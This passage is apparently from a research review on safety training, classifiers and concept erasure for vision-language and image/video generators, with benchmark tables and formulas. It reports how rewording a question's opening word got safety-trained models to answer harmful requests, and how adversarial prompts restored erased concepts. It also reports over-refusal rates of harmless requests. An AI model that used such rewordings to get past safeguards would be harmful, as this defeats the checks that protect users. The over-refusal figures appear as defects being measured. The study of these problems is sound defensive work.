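Hu and colleagues then built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 pairs, and rewrote the questions so they no longer described the risk. Some of the pictures show obvious dangers, so the benchmark is broader than SIUO, but the text is always harmless. The table compares safe responses on VLSBench with those on SafeBench, an older test.

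| Model | Safety training | SafeBench | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None added | 50.6% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text only | 96.4% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text and pictures | 99.2% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None added | 87.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Text only | 98.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Text and pictures | 100% | 78.4% |

Text-only training seemed to have solved the problem on SafeBench, but on VLSBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B trained this way still gave unsafe responses in 86% of cases. Training with images worked better. Other methods that used images raised LLaVA's share of safe responses to 27% and 35%, so most of its responses were still unsafe. GPT-4o responded safely in only 21.4% of cases.

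Text-only training raised Qwen's score by 54 points, compared with 65 points for training with pictures. Qwen may connect pictures with text well enough to apply what it learned from text to both. Alternatively, training may have made it more cautious about everything. VLSBench can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it contains no pairs of harmless text and a harmless image.

Another experiment by the researchers shows why harmless pairs matter. When they removed the pictures from a sample of 200 cases, Qwen2-VL's share of safe responses rose from 16.0% to 29.5%, because refusals increased from 1.0% to 19.5%. The model could not have recognised danger in pictures it did not receive, but it may often have replied that the picture was missing, which would count as a safe refusal.

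A general instruction to consider safety also raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe responses, from under 7% to 44.5% on a sample of 500 cases. LLaVA may therefore have learned to recognize many of the hazards but seldom applied that learning without such an instruction. As with the other VLSBench results, some of the gain could come from increased caution that also affects harmless requests, so an operator would need to measure over-refusal before relying on the instruction.

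### Refusals that depend on an opening word

Safety training can also create associations. Its examples usually pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with ordinary answers. They are meant to teach the model which requests are harmful, but any other difference between the two groups can also help it predict when to refuse.

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that harmless and harmful questions tend to open with different words in VLGuard, a popular set of safety examples for vision-language models. One common word began more than 80% of the harmless questions, while another began only harmful ones. Both are everyday words unrelated to harm, and users can usually swap one for the other without changing their request.

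The researchers compared three versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B: the original model, one trained on VLGuard's refusals, and one treated with unlearning instead. They then reworded the questions to begin with either the word linked to answers or the word linked to refusals.

| Version of the model | Unsafe answers to harmful questions, before → after rewording | Refusals of harmless questions, before → after rewording |
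|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% → 90.3% | 0.4% → 0.4% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.2% → 55.0% | 4.5% → 91.8% |
| Unlearning | 1.3% → 10.2% | 1.3% → 7.6% |

Safety training seemed to work almost perfectly before the questions were reworded. Afterwards, the trained model gave unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful questions and refused more than nine in ten of the harmless ones. The original model refused as few harmless questions after the rewording as before, so the word began to trigger refusals only after safety training.

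The researchers reached 55% by trying three rewordings of each harmful question and counting a success if any of them worked. With only one rewording, the rate was 25%. Extra attempts also raised the original model's rate. But rewordings without the critical word remained ineffective against the model trained to refuse, so rewording alone did not cause the increase. When the researchers hid the opening word from the model, its tendency to refuse also changed in the expected direction.

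An incidental word can greatly reduce the chance that a model refuses a harmful request. Suppose that a training set contains 500 harmless questions with answers and 500 harmful questions with refusals. A certain word opens 400 of the harmless questions and 50 of the harmful ones, so its likelihood ratio for refusal is (50/500) / (400/500), or 1/8. If the subject of a request gives odds of 4:1 in favour of refusal, a model that treats the word as independent evidence will multiply those odds by 1/8, giving 1:2. The chance of a refusal falls from 80% to 33%, although the request is no less harmful.

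The effect also works in reverse. If another word opens 100 of the harmful questions and 5 of the harmless ones, its likelihood ratio is 20. Adding that word to an innocent request with 1:19 odds of refusal raises the odds to 20:19, or from a 5% chance to 51%. Real models don't calculate odds this explicitly, but training rewards them for using any feature that predicts the right response.

### Unlearning and irrelevant answers

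Unlearning avoids this problem by leaving refusals out of the training on harmful examples. In the version that worked best for Chen and colleagues, training reduces

‖M(x) − c v‖²

where M(x) is the model's internal state for a harmful example x, v is a random list of numbers and c sets its size. The training pushes the model's internal states for harmful material towards something meaningless. A second part of the training preserves its performance on ordinary tasks. Since the harmful examples do not come with refusals, the model has no reason to connect their opening words with refusing.

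The table shows that this greatly reduced both kinds of error. The model also kept most of its general ability, as its accuracy on four standard tests of questions about pictures fell by at most 1.8 percentage points. On a second safety test, SPA-VL, the unlearned model refused 18% of harmless questions before any rewording, compared with 69% for the model trained to refuse. It gave unsafe answers slightly more often, at 18% compared with 14%.

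The unlearned model was safe mainly because its answers were irrelevant. On VLGuard's harmful questions, 94% of its responses were about something else and fewer than 5% were refusals. An irrelevant answer may be acceptable when someone is trying to misuse a model, but a person about to put their hands in a fire needs a warning. By the standard of *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, an irrelevant answer to that person may be safe but isn't useful.

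Chen and colleagues also tested another form of unlearning, which produced about as many refusals as irrelevant answers. The opening words affected it somewhat more, and after rewording it gave 13% unsafe answers and 12% needless refusals.

### A word list that nobody wrote

Text-only models have similar problems. One is "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to certain words rather than to their meaning. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) traces the term to XSTest, a test of how often models refuse safe requests.

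*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) explains how safety training could lead a model to refuse harmless prompts. Responses in safety examples often begin with the same stock refusal, and training repeatedly pairs that refusal with whatever wording the harmful prompts share. Harmless prompts with similar wording can then trigger it too.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) isolated such wording by removing the openly harmful words from training prompts. Suppose an operator trains a model to refuse requests such as "write a poem about a storm at sea". Removing the storm leaves "write a poem about the sea", which the model may also learn to refuse. In the models' internal calculations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to this leftover wording than the harmless requests they accepted were.

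Safety training that stops most harmful prompts can also make models reject many harmless ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training enabled two language models to resist more than 90% of harmful prompts, but models trained this way also rejected over 20% of prompts that only looked toxic.

A trained guard can therefore act like a keyword filter, even though its developers meant it to judge meaning. It is worse in one respect, because the operator can't read its list of words, which is implicit in the model's weights and may include words that nobody would have thought to add.

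Images can contain misleading cues too. In *SAVeS*, Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem (2026) added coloured circles to scenes without changing the objects in them, and found that such markers could substantially alter a model's safety decisions. They infer that models rely on learned associations, such as red with danger, instead of properly assessing the scene. The circles can help a model notice a real hazard, but they can also cause a needless refusal when they mark something harmless.

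Hinojosa and colleagues score a model's decision separately from its reason. In one example, the user asks a robot to put the items on a counter into a glass jar. This is fine if the items are sweets but dangerous if they are detergent pods and the jar has a label for children. If a model refuses in the dangerous case because the glass might break, they count this as a refusal but not as correct recognition of the hazard. They also use safe versions of the scenes to measure needless refusals.

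Training examples can use the same kind of contrast. Lee, Shu and Xiong selected 700 ordinary photographs and had a model write two questions for each, one harmless and one that became dangerous only with the photograph. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer the first and refuse the second. Each photograph appeared once with an answer and once with a refusal, so the model could not tell from the photograph alone whether to answer or refuse.

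With these 1,400 examples, the model's share of safe answers on SIUO rose from 26.3% to 69.5%, and it refused 7.0% of harmless requests from VLGuard. A much more elaborate method, whose training data included about 123,000 examples, reached 61.1% on SIUO but refused 42.3% of the harmless requests. The researchers counted these refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they could have missed refusals in unusual wording. The two training sets also differ in many ways besides their use of contrasting pairs, so the comparison doesn't prove that the pairs caused the better results.

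Contrasting pairs do not remove every shortcut. A model wrote all the questions, so the dangerous ones may share phrasing that the harmless ones lack. An operator can look for such shortcuts by replacing one incidental word at a time and counting how often the tested model's decision changes.

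## Detectors that judge combinations and outputs

An operator who wants to catch what a word list misses can use a detector that checks the meaning of the whole prompt, the prompt together with an attached picture, or the finished output.

### What a prompt classifier cannot know

A prompt classifier can detect a storm in "lightning, black clouds and waves breaking over the harbour wall" and recognise that "no storm in sight" isn't a request for one. This is why GPT-4 stopped many of the implied requests that a strict word list let through to a video generator.

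"An old lighthouse on a rocky coast in November" is a harder prompt to judge because it doesn't mention a storm. A language model may associate lighthouses with storms, but it learned this largely from text, while the generator learned from captioned pictures. In the test with copyrighted characters, word counts from captions usually predicted the generator's output better than counts from ordinary text. A language model might therefore predict storms that the generator rarely draws and miss others that it draws often. The operator could give the language model the generator's measured rates, but would have to measure them again for every new version.

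Even a classifier that estimated the exact risk of every prompt could not tell which pictures would be harmful, because the same prompt gives a different picture each time. If 1,000 users ask for "a lighthouse" and 100 of the pictures contain a storm, the classifier can either reject all 1,000 requests or allow all 100 storm pictures. Only a check on the pictures can separate those 100 from the other 900.

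### Scoring text and image together

Many video generators accept a picture along with the prompt. The picture typically sets the opening scene, and the text describes what happens next. Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptGuard*, built a detector for such requests:

1. CLIP turns the picture and the prompt into two lists of 768 numbers.
2. A small network adjusts each list in light of the other, decides how much weight to give the picture and the text, and merges them.
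3. The detector compares the result with the encoded names of 200 forbidden concepts, which cover sexual content, violence, hate and illegal activity. Each concept gets a score.
4. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the request and passes on the concepts that scored highest.

CLIP itself stays fixed, and the rest of the detector learns from a loss much like CLIP's. For a forbidden request x_i that illustrates the concept c_i, training minimises

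−log [ exp(s(x_i, c_i)/τ) / ( Σ_j exp(s(x_i, c_j)/τ) + exp(s(x_i′, c_i)/τ) ) ]

where s is the score, τ is a learned scale factor and x_i′ is a harmless version of the same request. The detector lowers its loss by scoring the right concept above the others, and the forbidden request above its harmless version.

ConceptGuard still relies on a fixed list, but it compares meanings instead of spellings. When the text was unsafe and the picture harmless, its accuracy was 99.1% with the usual word for the concept, 99.2% with a synonym and 98.7% with wording designed to avoid detection. Across all tests on Ma and colleagues' own data, it averaged 97.6%, compared with 91.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a far larger vision-language model. Its accuracy was 96.0% on 2,085 cases adapted from another benchmark that were not used in its training.

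These results are less informative about combinations than they seem. In every unsafe case, the text or the picture was unsafe by itself, and often both were, so a detector could do well by judging the two separately.

One of the alternatives that Ma and colleagues tested used separate checks for the text and the picture. It matched ConceptGuard whenever the text was unsafe. Its average was lower, at 91.9%, because it scored 77.3% on unsafe pictures with harmless text, where ConceptGuard scored 94.4%. A better picture check might have closed this gap without using the text.

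The harmless cases may also have been too easy. A language model wrote them by turning each unsafe prompt into something positive and wholesome, so the detector may partly have learned to tell grim scenes from cheerful ones. Harmless but gloomy requests, such as a funeral in the rain, would be a better test of false alarms.

### Changing the request instead of blocking it

When ConceptGuard flags a request, a second stage changes the request and lets the generator continue. It takes the 15 concepts with the highest scores and removes their meaning from the encoded prompt. If the encoded concepts are the columns of a matrix E, then

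P = E(EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀ

is the projection onto the space they span. For a word with encoding t, Pt is the part that a mixture of the concepts can reproduce, and t − Pt is the rest. The software replaces t with t − Pt for the words closest to the forbidden concepts. In a two-dimensional example with "storm" at (1, 0), a word at (0.8, 0.6) would become (0, 0.6) and keep only the part of its meaning unrelated to storms.

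The software uses the altered prompt for the first 13 denoising steps, when the layout takes shape, and then returns to the original. An image editor also removes the highest-scoring concept from the user's picture.

Ma and colleagues tested this on 100 unsafe requests with CogVideoX, an open video generator. A vision-language model judged 90% of the videos harmful without the intervention and 10% with it. Editing only the picture gave 62%. SAFREE, an older method that changes only the text and uses a fixed set of concepts, gave 80%.

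Part of the improvement may come from disturbing the prompt rather than from removing the right concepts. Without any intervention, 24 of the 25 requests for violent content produced harmful videos. Removing a fixed list of violence-related concepts reduced this to 20, but removing a list of sex-related concepts reduced it to 12, even though that list would be expected to help less. The samples are small, so chance could explain some of the difference.

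Because the researchers measured only harmfulness at this stage, a garbled or irrelevant video counted as a success. Damaged pictures had similarly made some diffusion models look safer than they were. Still, the full method, which chose concepts for each request, left only 4 harmful videos out of 25 in the violence category, so choosing the right concepts probably matters too.

### Sets of harmless pictures

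Pictures can together suggest a harmful meaning that none of them shows alone, just as a packed suitcase, an alarm clock set for four in the morning and a waiting taxi suggest an early flight. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors notice such meanings. ConceptGuard lacks this kind of test.

The researchers assembled 1,434 sets of pictures that were harmless individually but harmful together. The sets cover seven categories, including violence, regulated goods and financial crime. Image generators produced the pictures for most of the sets, and the rest came from existing collections. The researchers added an equal number of safe sets, then used 2,294 sets for training and kept 287 harmful and 287 safe ones for testing.

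The four commercial moderation services in the test accept one picture at a time, so Lv and colleagues gave them each set joined into a single picture. They tested other models with both separate and joined pictures.

| Detector | Separate pictures: harmful sets caught | Separate pictures: safe sets cleared | Joined picture: harmful sets caught | Joined picture: safe sets cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
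| Alibaba | – | – | 10% | 95% |
| OpenAI moderation | – | – | 16% | 97% |
| Baidu | – | – | 22% | 97% |
| Tencent | – | – | 30% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6% | 99% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45% | 96% | 40% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 94% | 59% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 81% | 71% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 67% | 64% | 91% |
| MiShield | 92% | 90% | 70% | 97% |

The commercial services caught only 10% to 30% of the harmful sets. These low rates are partly due to joining the pictures, which also lowered GPT-5.4's rate by 17 percentage points. But GPT-5.4 still caught almost twice as many joined sets as Tencent, the best of the four services. Llama Guard 4, an open model trained for moderation, did worse than any of them, perhaps because its training focused on openly harmful content.

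Claude Opus 4.6 caught more harmful sets than any other detector but also flagged a third of the safe ones. When the pictures were joined, it caught far fewer harmful sets and cleared far more safe ones. How an operator presents the pictures can therefore change a detector's behaviour as much as switching models.

The results for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude are probably somewhat too high, because these models also helped to label the data. When all three agreed on a set, their verdict became the label, and people decided only the remaining cases. Each model would therefore be marked correct on any set the three had agreed on, unless it changed its answer.

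### Training on objects and relations

MiShield is Lv and colleagues' own detector. They built it from Qwen3-VL-8B, which caught only 45% of the harmful sets before the extra training. A more capable model first wrote an analysis of each training set, in steps that the early-flight example can illustrate:

1. It listed three to five important things in each picture, such as objects, people, actions or emotions. Here, these would include the suitcase, the clock and the taxi.
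2. It described how things in different pictures relate to each other. Someone has packed the suitcase, the clock will wake them early, and the taxi will take them somewhere.
3. It inferred what the whole set implies, namely an early departure, and whether that is safe.

It then shortened the analysis to three sentences and dropped details that did not affect the verdict. Qwen learned to write this short analysis r followed by the label y. For a set of pictures I, training minimises

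−log π(r, y | I) = −log π(r | I) − log π(y | r, I)

where π is the probability that the model assigns. The second term makes the label depend on the analysis as well as on the pictures, so the model has to connect the pictures before it gives a verdict.

The trained model caught 92% of the harmful sets and cleared 90% of the safe ones, but it is unclear how much the written analysis contributed. Leaving out the sentence about objects reduced accuracy from 91.1% to 88.0%, and leaving out any other part reduced it by about a point or less. However, the paper describes these reduced versions as built on a smaller Qwen model, and the full version of that model scored only 87.6%. If this description is right, every reduced version did better than the full one of the same size. The paper also doesn't include a version trained on the labels alone, which would have been a useful comparison.

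MiShield learned something that applies beyond its training categories. When Lv and colleagues tested it on categories kept out of training, its accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 84.7% for GPT-5.4. However, most of the harmful sets came from image generators, and if more of the safe sets were real photographs, the model could have learned the shortcut of telling generated images from photographs.

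It both raised false alarms and missed harmful content. It mistook pictures of a meat market and a table of anatomical models for a trade in human organs, and it mistook a set about illegal drugs for one about packing sweets. GPT-5.4 also raised a false alarm when it read pictures of collectible tickets, cash and handwritten notes as an illegal deal instead of an exchange between hobbyists. Detectors like these use learned associations to connect the pictures, so a misleading association can cause a false alarm just as easily as it can make a generator add a storm.

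### Why most alarms would be false

Half of the test sets were harmful, but harmful sets are presumably rare on a real service. If 1 in 1,000 were harmful, 100,000 sets would include 100 harmful ones and 99,900 safe ones. At the rates measured with separate pictures, GPT-5.4 would catch 75.6% of the harmful sets, or about 76, and wrongly flag 6.27% of the safe ones, or about 6,260. Its precision, the share of flagged sets that are harmful, would be about 1.2%, compared with 92% on the balanced test.

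Most alarms from the other detectors would also be false. When the pictures were joined, Qwen3-VL-8B and MiShield flagged fewer safe sets, which raised their share of correct alarms, but they also caught fewer harmful sets. Qwen's best figure is uncertain because it is based on only 3 false alarms among the 287 safe sets.

| Detector | Pictures | True alarms per 100,000 sets | False alarms per 100,000 sets | Alarms that are right |
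|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Joined | 16 | 3,480 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Separate | 76 | 6,260 | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Separate | 86 | 18,800 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Separate | 94 | 32,700 | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Separate | 45 | 3,830 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Joined | 40 | 1,050 | 3.7% |
| MiShield | Separate | 92 | 9,750 | 0.9% |
| MiShield | Joined | 70 | 3,140 | 2.2% |

An alarm is evidence in the same sense as a cue, so the odds form of Bayes' rule applies to it as well:

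odds(harmful | alarm) = odds(harmful) × [ P(alarm | harmful) / P(alarm | safe) ]

For GPT-5.4, the ratio in brackets is 75.6/6.27, or about 12, so an alarm raises the odds from 1:999 to 12:999. MiShield's ratio, also with separate pictures, is about 9. MiShield was the most accurate detector on the balanced test, but an alarm from GPT-5.4 is stronger evidence here because GPT-5.4 flags fewer safe sets.

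For half of its alarms to be right, a detector that caught as many harmful sets as GPT-5.4 could flag at most about 1 in 1,300 safe ones. A test with 287 safe sets can't confirm a rate that low, because even a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of safe sets would have a 6% chance of flagging none of the 287. Lv and colleagues included these sets to test whether detectors over-interpret innocent pictures, so ordinary photo albums may cause fewer false alarms, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall about eightyfold.

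A second check can reduce false alarms. If GPT-5.4 and MiShield made their mistakes independently, acting only when both raised an alarm would leave about 70 true alarms and 610 false ones, so about 10% would be right. But this rule would miss 30 harmful sets instead of 24. In practice, both detectors would probably misclassify some of the same suspicious-looking scenes, so the gain would be smaller.

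The harm from false alarms also depends on what happens next. Sending 6,300 sets to a slower, more careful check may be feasible, but deleting them would punish thousands of people for innocent pictures.

### What an output classifier can miss

An output classifier that recognises storms can find one in a lighthouse picture whether the user asked for it, hinted at it or got it by accident, so it doesn't have to predict what the generator will add. The classifier can still be used if the generator is replaced, though pictures in an unfamiliar style may reduce its accuracy.

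Some harm can't be detected from the output alone. "Close to the middle, where it is warmest" is harmless by itself but dangerous as an answer to someone who has shared a photograph of a fire and asked where to put their hands. To catch this, the classifier needs the question and the photograph as well as the answer.

Video is harder to check because examining every frame takes a lot of computation. If the software checks one frame per second, it has only a 20% chance of catching a flash of lightning that lasts a fifth of a second.

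A service that returns several pictures for one prompt has to check them together as well as individually. Separate checks on pictures of a suitcase, a clock and a taxi would not detect that together they suggest an early flight.

### How often deployed checks catch bad pictures

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) contains unusually detailed figures for a system that checks both prompts and pictures.

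To measure the layers, the company generated pictures from 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden content. An automated grader judged ten times whether each picture broke the company's rules, and the company used the consensus. It then calculated how many of the forbidden pictures each layer would have stopped. It repeated the test in thinking mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools before generating a picture.

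| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

In standard mode, 156 forbidden pictures came from prompts that passed the prompt check. The image check caught 129 of them (83%), compared with 89% of the pictures whose prompts the first check had flagged. In thinking mode, the rates were 76% and 78%. The image check was therefore nearly as effective when the prompt had passed the first check, and catching those pictures is the main reason to have it. Some of those prompts may have described the forbidden content in wording that the prompt check didn't recognize, so the figures may cover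 paraphrase as well as association.

The prompt check caught less than half of the forbidden pictures in thinking mode. OpenAI says this mode tends to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. It may do this most reliably for openly harmful requests, in which case the remaining forbidden pictures would come mainly from prompts that are hard to judge. Roughly 0.9% of the pictures in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode were forbidden and passed both checks. These rates are similar because thinking mode produced fewer forbidden pictures but the checks missed a larger share of them.

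These rates depend on the grader. If the grader misses the same kinds of pictures as the image check, the true number of misses is higher than reported.

The next version, Images 2.5, added a check that analyses an uploaded picture together with the prompt to detect harmful edits. OpenAI did not publish a separate error rate for this check. In OpenAI's overall test, 1.09% of adversarial prompts produced a forbidden picture that passed every check with one of the two new models, and 1.41% did with the other, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts. The differences were not statistically significant. Images 2.0 had scored 0.9% in its own card, so figures from different cards are not directly comparable.

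The safeguards' performance also varied by type of content. With the better of the two new models, the system blocked 89% of the prompts meant to produce sexual pictures and turned most of the rest into safe ones. For hate, it blocked only 12% of prompts, and 88% led to safe pictures. Forbidden pictures got through most often, at a rate of 2.9%, for prompts about crime and other wrongdoing.

Users of other services may have less protection. *A Safety Report* gives safe rates of 52% for Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on a public set of test prompts. Nano Banana Pro often drew a milder version of what was requested, while Seedream tended either to block a request or to let very harmful pictures through. The prompts differ from OpenAI's, so these results don't show that OpenAI's system is safer.

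For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes a system that can refuse a request because of its text or an attached picture. After generation, the system also checks a transcript of the audio, which helps catch spoken threats but usually omits other sounds, such as a scream or a gunshot, so it would have to detect those another way. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* adds that videos with a user's likeness have stricter safeguards and that teenagers' feeds exclude some mature content. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* notes that OpenAI's description includes no external evaluation data.

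### The missing false-alarm rates

The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report how often the systems reject harmless requests. OpenAI's earlier *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports this rate, measured by reusing conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards. With checks on the prompt and the output, the image generator produced forbidden content in 4.5% of the relevant cases and refused 5.9% of the permitted requests. When the chat model could also refuse, forbidden content fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, because these permitted requests came from attempts to get around the safeguards.

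OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create more than half a billion pictures a day with the company's image tools. If the checks wrongly blocked 1% of that number, they would stop more than five million harmless pictures a day.

Published evaluations are also rare for classifiers that detect images of child sexual abuse. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcome OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to release such a classifier with details of its evaluation. They write that platforms have had to rely on a few opaque systems to find previously unidentified images.

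AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports that, in a test on pictures users had uploaded to ChatGPT, the new classifier found nearly as many abuse images as before while sending 48% fewer pictures to human reviewers. The share of reviewed pictures that showed abuse therefore roughly doubled.

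## Removing or suppressing associations inside the model

Detectors leave the generator unchanged. If it has learned to add storms to pictures of lighthouses, it will keep adding them, and the detector has to catch each one. An operator who controls the model can also try to stop it from drawing the storms.

### Erasing a concept by name

Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. A widely used method called ESD needs only the concept's name. As Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAGE*, it works as follows:

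1. The operator copies the generator. The original stays fixed, and only the copy changes.
2. The original predicts the noise in a noisy picture twice, once with the concept's name c and once with an empty prompt.
3. The software combines the two predictions into a target that points away from the concept.
4. Training brings the copy's own prediction for c closer to this target.

In symbols, the target is

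ε_target = ε_orig(x_t, t, ∅) − η [ ε_orig(x_t, t, c) − ε_orig(x_t, t, ∅) ]

and training minimises ‖ε_copy(x_t, t, c) − ε_target‖². This is classifier-free guidance in reverse, with η as its strength. Under the same approximation as before, the copy should respond to c with pictures distributed according to

p̃(x | c) ∝ p(x) × [ p(x) / p(x | c) ]^η

Suppose the odds of a storm are 9:1 with the prompt "storm" and 1:199 with an empty prompt. At η = 1, erasure would lower the 9:1 odds to (1/199) × (1/199) / 9, or about 1:356,000.

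But c is the only prompt in this loss. The output for "an old lighthouse on a rocky coast in November" changes only because all prompts share the same network weights. An operator wants the change to affect every prompt that leads to a storm and no others. Training on the name alone gives little control over which prompts are affected, and most of the problems with erasure result from this lack of control.

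### Other routes to the same picture

Zhu and colleagues argue that methods which repeatedly erase one fixed word overfit to that word, so indirect or suggestive prompts still produce the concept. Because nobody can list every such prompt in advance, their method, SAGE, uses the partly erased model itself to find text encodings that still evoke the concept, erases those too, and repeats the process. It also trains the model to preserve the relationships between prompts unrelated to the concept, with extra training for those that have drifted most.

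SAGE retrains only the text encoder, so an operator can reuse the result in other generators with the same encoder. It doesn't change the denoiser, which has learned its own associations from captioned pictures.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, tried from the start to cover more of the concept being erased. Their method, TICoE, uses a language model to write many descriptions of the concept, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for a church. Each training step erases a random weighted average of the descriptions' encodings. TICoE also trains on pictures of the concept at several scales, which is meant to help it separate the concept from things that only look similar.

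The table shows their results for erasing guns from Stable Diffusion. The adversarial test, called UDA, searches for prompts that make the model draw guns again. The last column shows how well each model could still draw a camera.

| Method | Guns, standard test | Guns, adversarial test | Cameras preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | – | 93% |
| ESD | 2% | 20% | 68% |
| UCE | 8% | 36% | 87% |
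| FMN | 26% | 64% | 86% |
| SPM | 22% | 60% | 86% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| TICoE | 0% | 2% | 92% |

ESD seemed to remove guns almost completely, but they reappeared in a fifth of cases under the adversarial test. Co-Erasing, an older method that also trains on pictures, was more thorough but did much more damage. Its scores for phones and umbrellas fell to 53% and 56%. Li and colleagues attribute such damage to features, such as shape, pose and setting, that the erased object shares with harmless objects.

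TICoE did best on both measures, but its adversarial result may be partly luck. The chosen version had a rate of 2% on the adversarial test, while the versions with 20 and 40 descriptions had rates of 12% and 20%, so the rate does not change smoothly with the number of descriptions. All the rates on this test are multiples of 2%, which suggests that it used only about 50 prompts.

Adversarial prompts are also often strings that no ordinary user would type. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested erasure on prompts that imply forbidden content in ordinary, harmless words. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, these prompts produced sexual images 98% of the time before erasure. The rate was 80% after ESD, 30% after UCE and 20% after a method called Receler.

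Huang and colleagues conclude that erasure based on explicit concepts has a blind spot for association, but their figures only partly support this. On prompts they class as explicit, the success rate fell from 45% to 39% with ESD, 18% with UCE and 8% with Receler. Each method therefore removed a similar share of the successes among explicit and associated prompts: about 13% and 18% respectively for ESD, 60% and 69% for UCE, and 82% and 80% for Receler. More associated prompts still worked after erasure mainly because more of them had worked before it. The comparison is rough because the "explicit" prompts came from I2P, the collection of user prompts described earlier, and some I2P prompts contain no openly forbidden words.

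### Erasing a combination but keeping its parts

Erasing single concepts doesn't help when the harm comes from combining harmless ones. An operator who wants to prevent pictures of underage drinking can't sensibly erase children or wine. In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) present CoGFD, a method that aims to make a generator much less likely to produce images of a given theme while keeping it about equally good at everything else.

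CoGFD begins by finding other combinations of concepts with the same theme as the one to be erased. To use a harmless example, an operator who erased only "children throw snowballs" would leave "two friends pelt each other with snow". One language model builds a graph of such combinations, recording which mean the same, which are special cases of others, and which single concepts each one contains. A second language model checks the links and requests corrections until it finds no more errors. The software then repeats the process, starting from one of the new combinations.

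Next, CoGFD retrains the generator to separate the concepts. For a prompt p, it measures how far the retrained model's noise predictions have moved from the original's:

D(p) = Σ_t ‖ε_new(x_t, t, p) − ε_orig(x_t, t, p)‖

The sum covers only the early denoising steps. For a combination m with parts c₁ to c_k, training minimises

α exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) exp( D(c₁) + … + D(c_k) )

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term falls as the model's response to the combination changes, and the second rises as its response to the individual parts changes. With α = 0.5, the loss starts at 1. If D(m) rises to 2 and the parts stay the same, the loss falls to 0.57. If the total for the parts also rises to 2, it climbs to 3.76. Changing the combination can never lower the loss by more than 0.5, but the penalty for damaging the parts has no upper limit.

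Nothing in the loss specifies what the model should draw in place of the combination. It only has to be different.

The choice of early steps matters a lot. Nie and colleagues trained versions of CoGFD on different parts of the denoising process and used a CLIP-based score to measure how well the pictures matched the prompts. A good result is a low score for the combination and high scores for each concept alone.

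| Steps used in training | Match with combination | Match with single concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| First quarter | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| Second quarter | 29.6 | 29.9 |
| Third quarter | 31.1 | 30.1 |
| Last quarter | 31.0 | 30.2 |

This agrees with the earlier finding that diffusion models set the layout first. Whether a child and a snowball appear in the same picture depends largely on the layout, so changes made after the layout is set come too late.

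The results also depend on the links in the graph. Without the links from combinations to their parts, the score for single concepts fell to 25.0, because training no longer protected those concepts. Without the links between equivalent combinations, the score for the combination rose to 27.7.

Nie and colleagues then tested ten inappropriate themes, each with 100 combinations of harmless concepts. They erased one combination per theme, generated five pictures for each of the other 99, and had people judge whether the pictures still showed the theme. For every theme, CoGFD left fewer pictures that did than any of five other erasure methods. However, CoGFD could use its graph to add related combinations, while the other methods had only the one they were given. Giving every method the same list of combinations would show how much of the advantage comes from the retraining.

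Another test shows more clearly how well individual concepts survive when their combination is erased. The researchers erased 100 pairs of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in a sketch style, and then requested pairs that shared one element with an erased pair.

| Method | Same object, new style: object recognised | New object, same style: style recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 98.8% | 98.8% |
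| CoGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| CA | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| FMN | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

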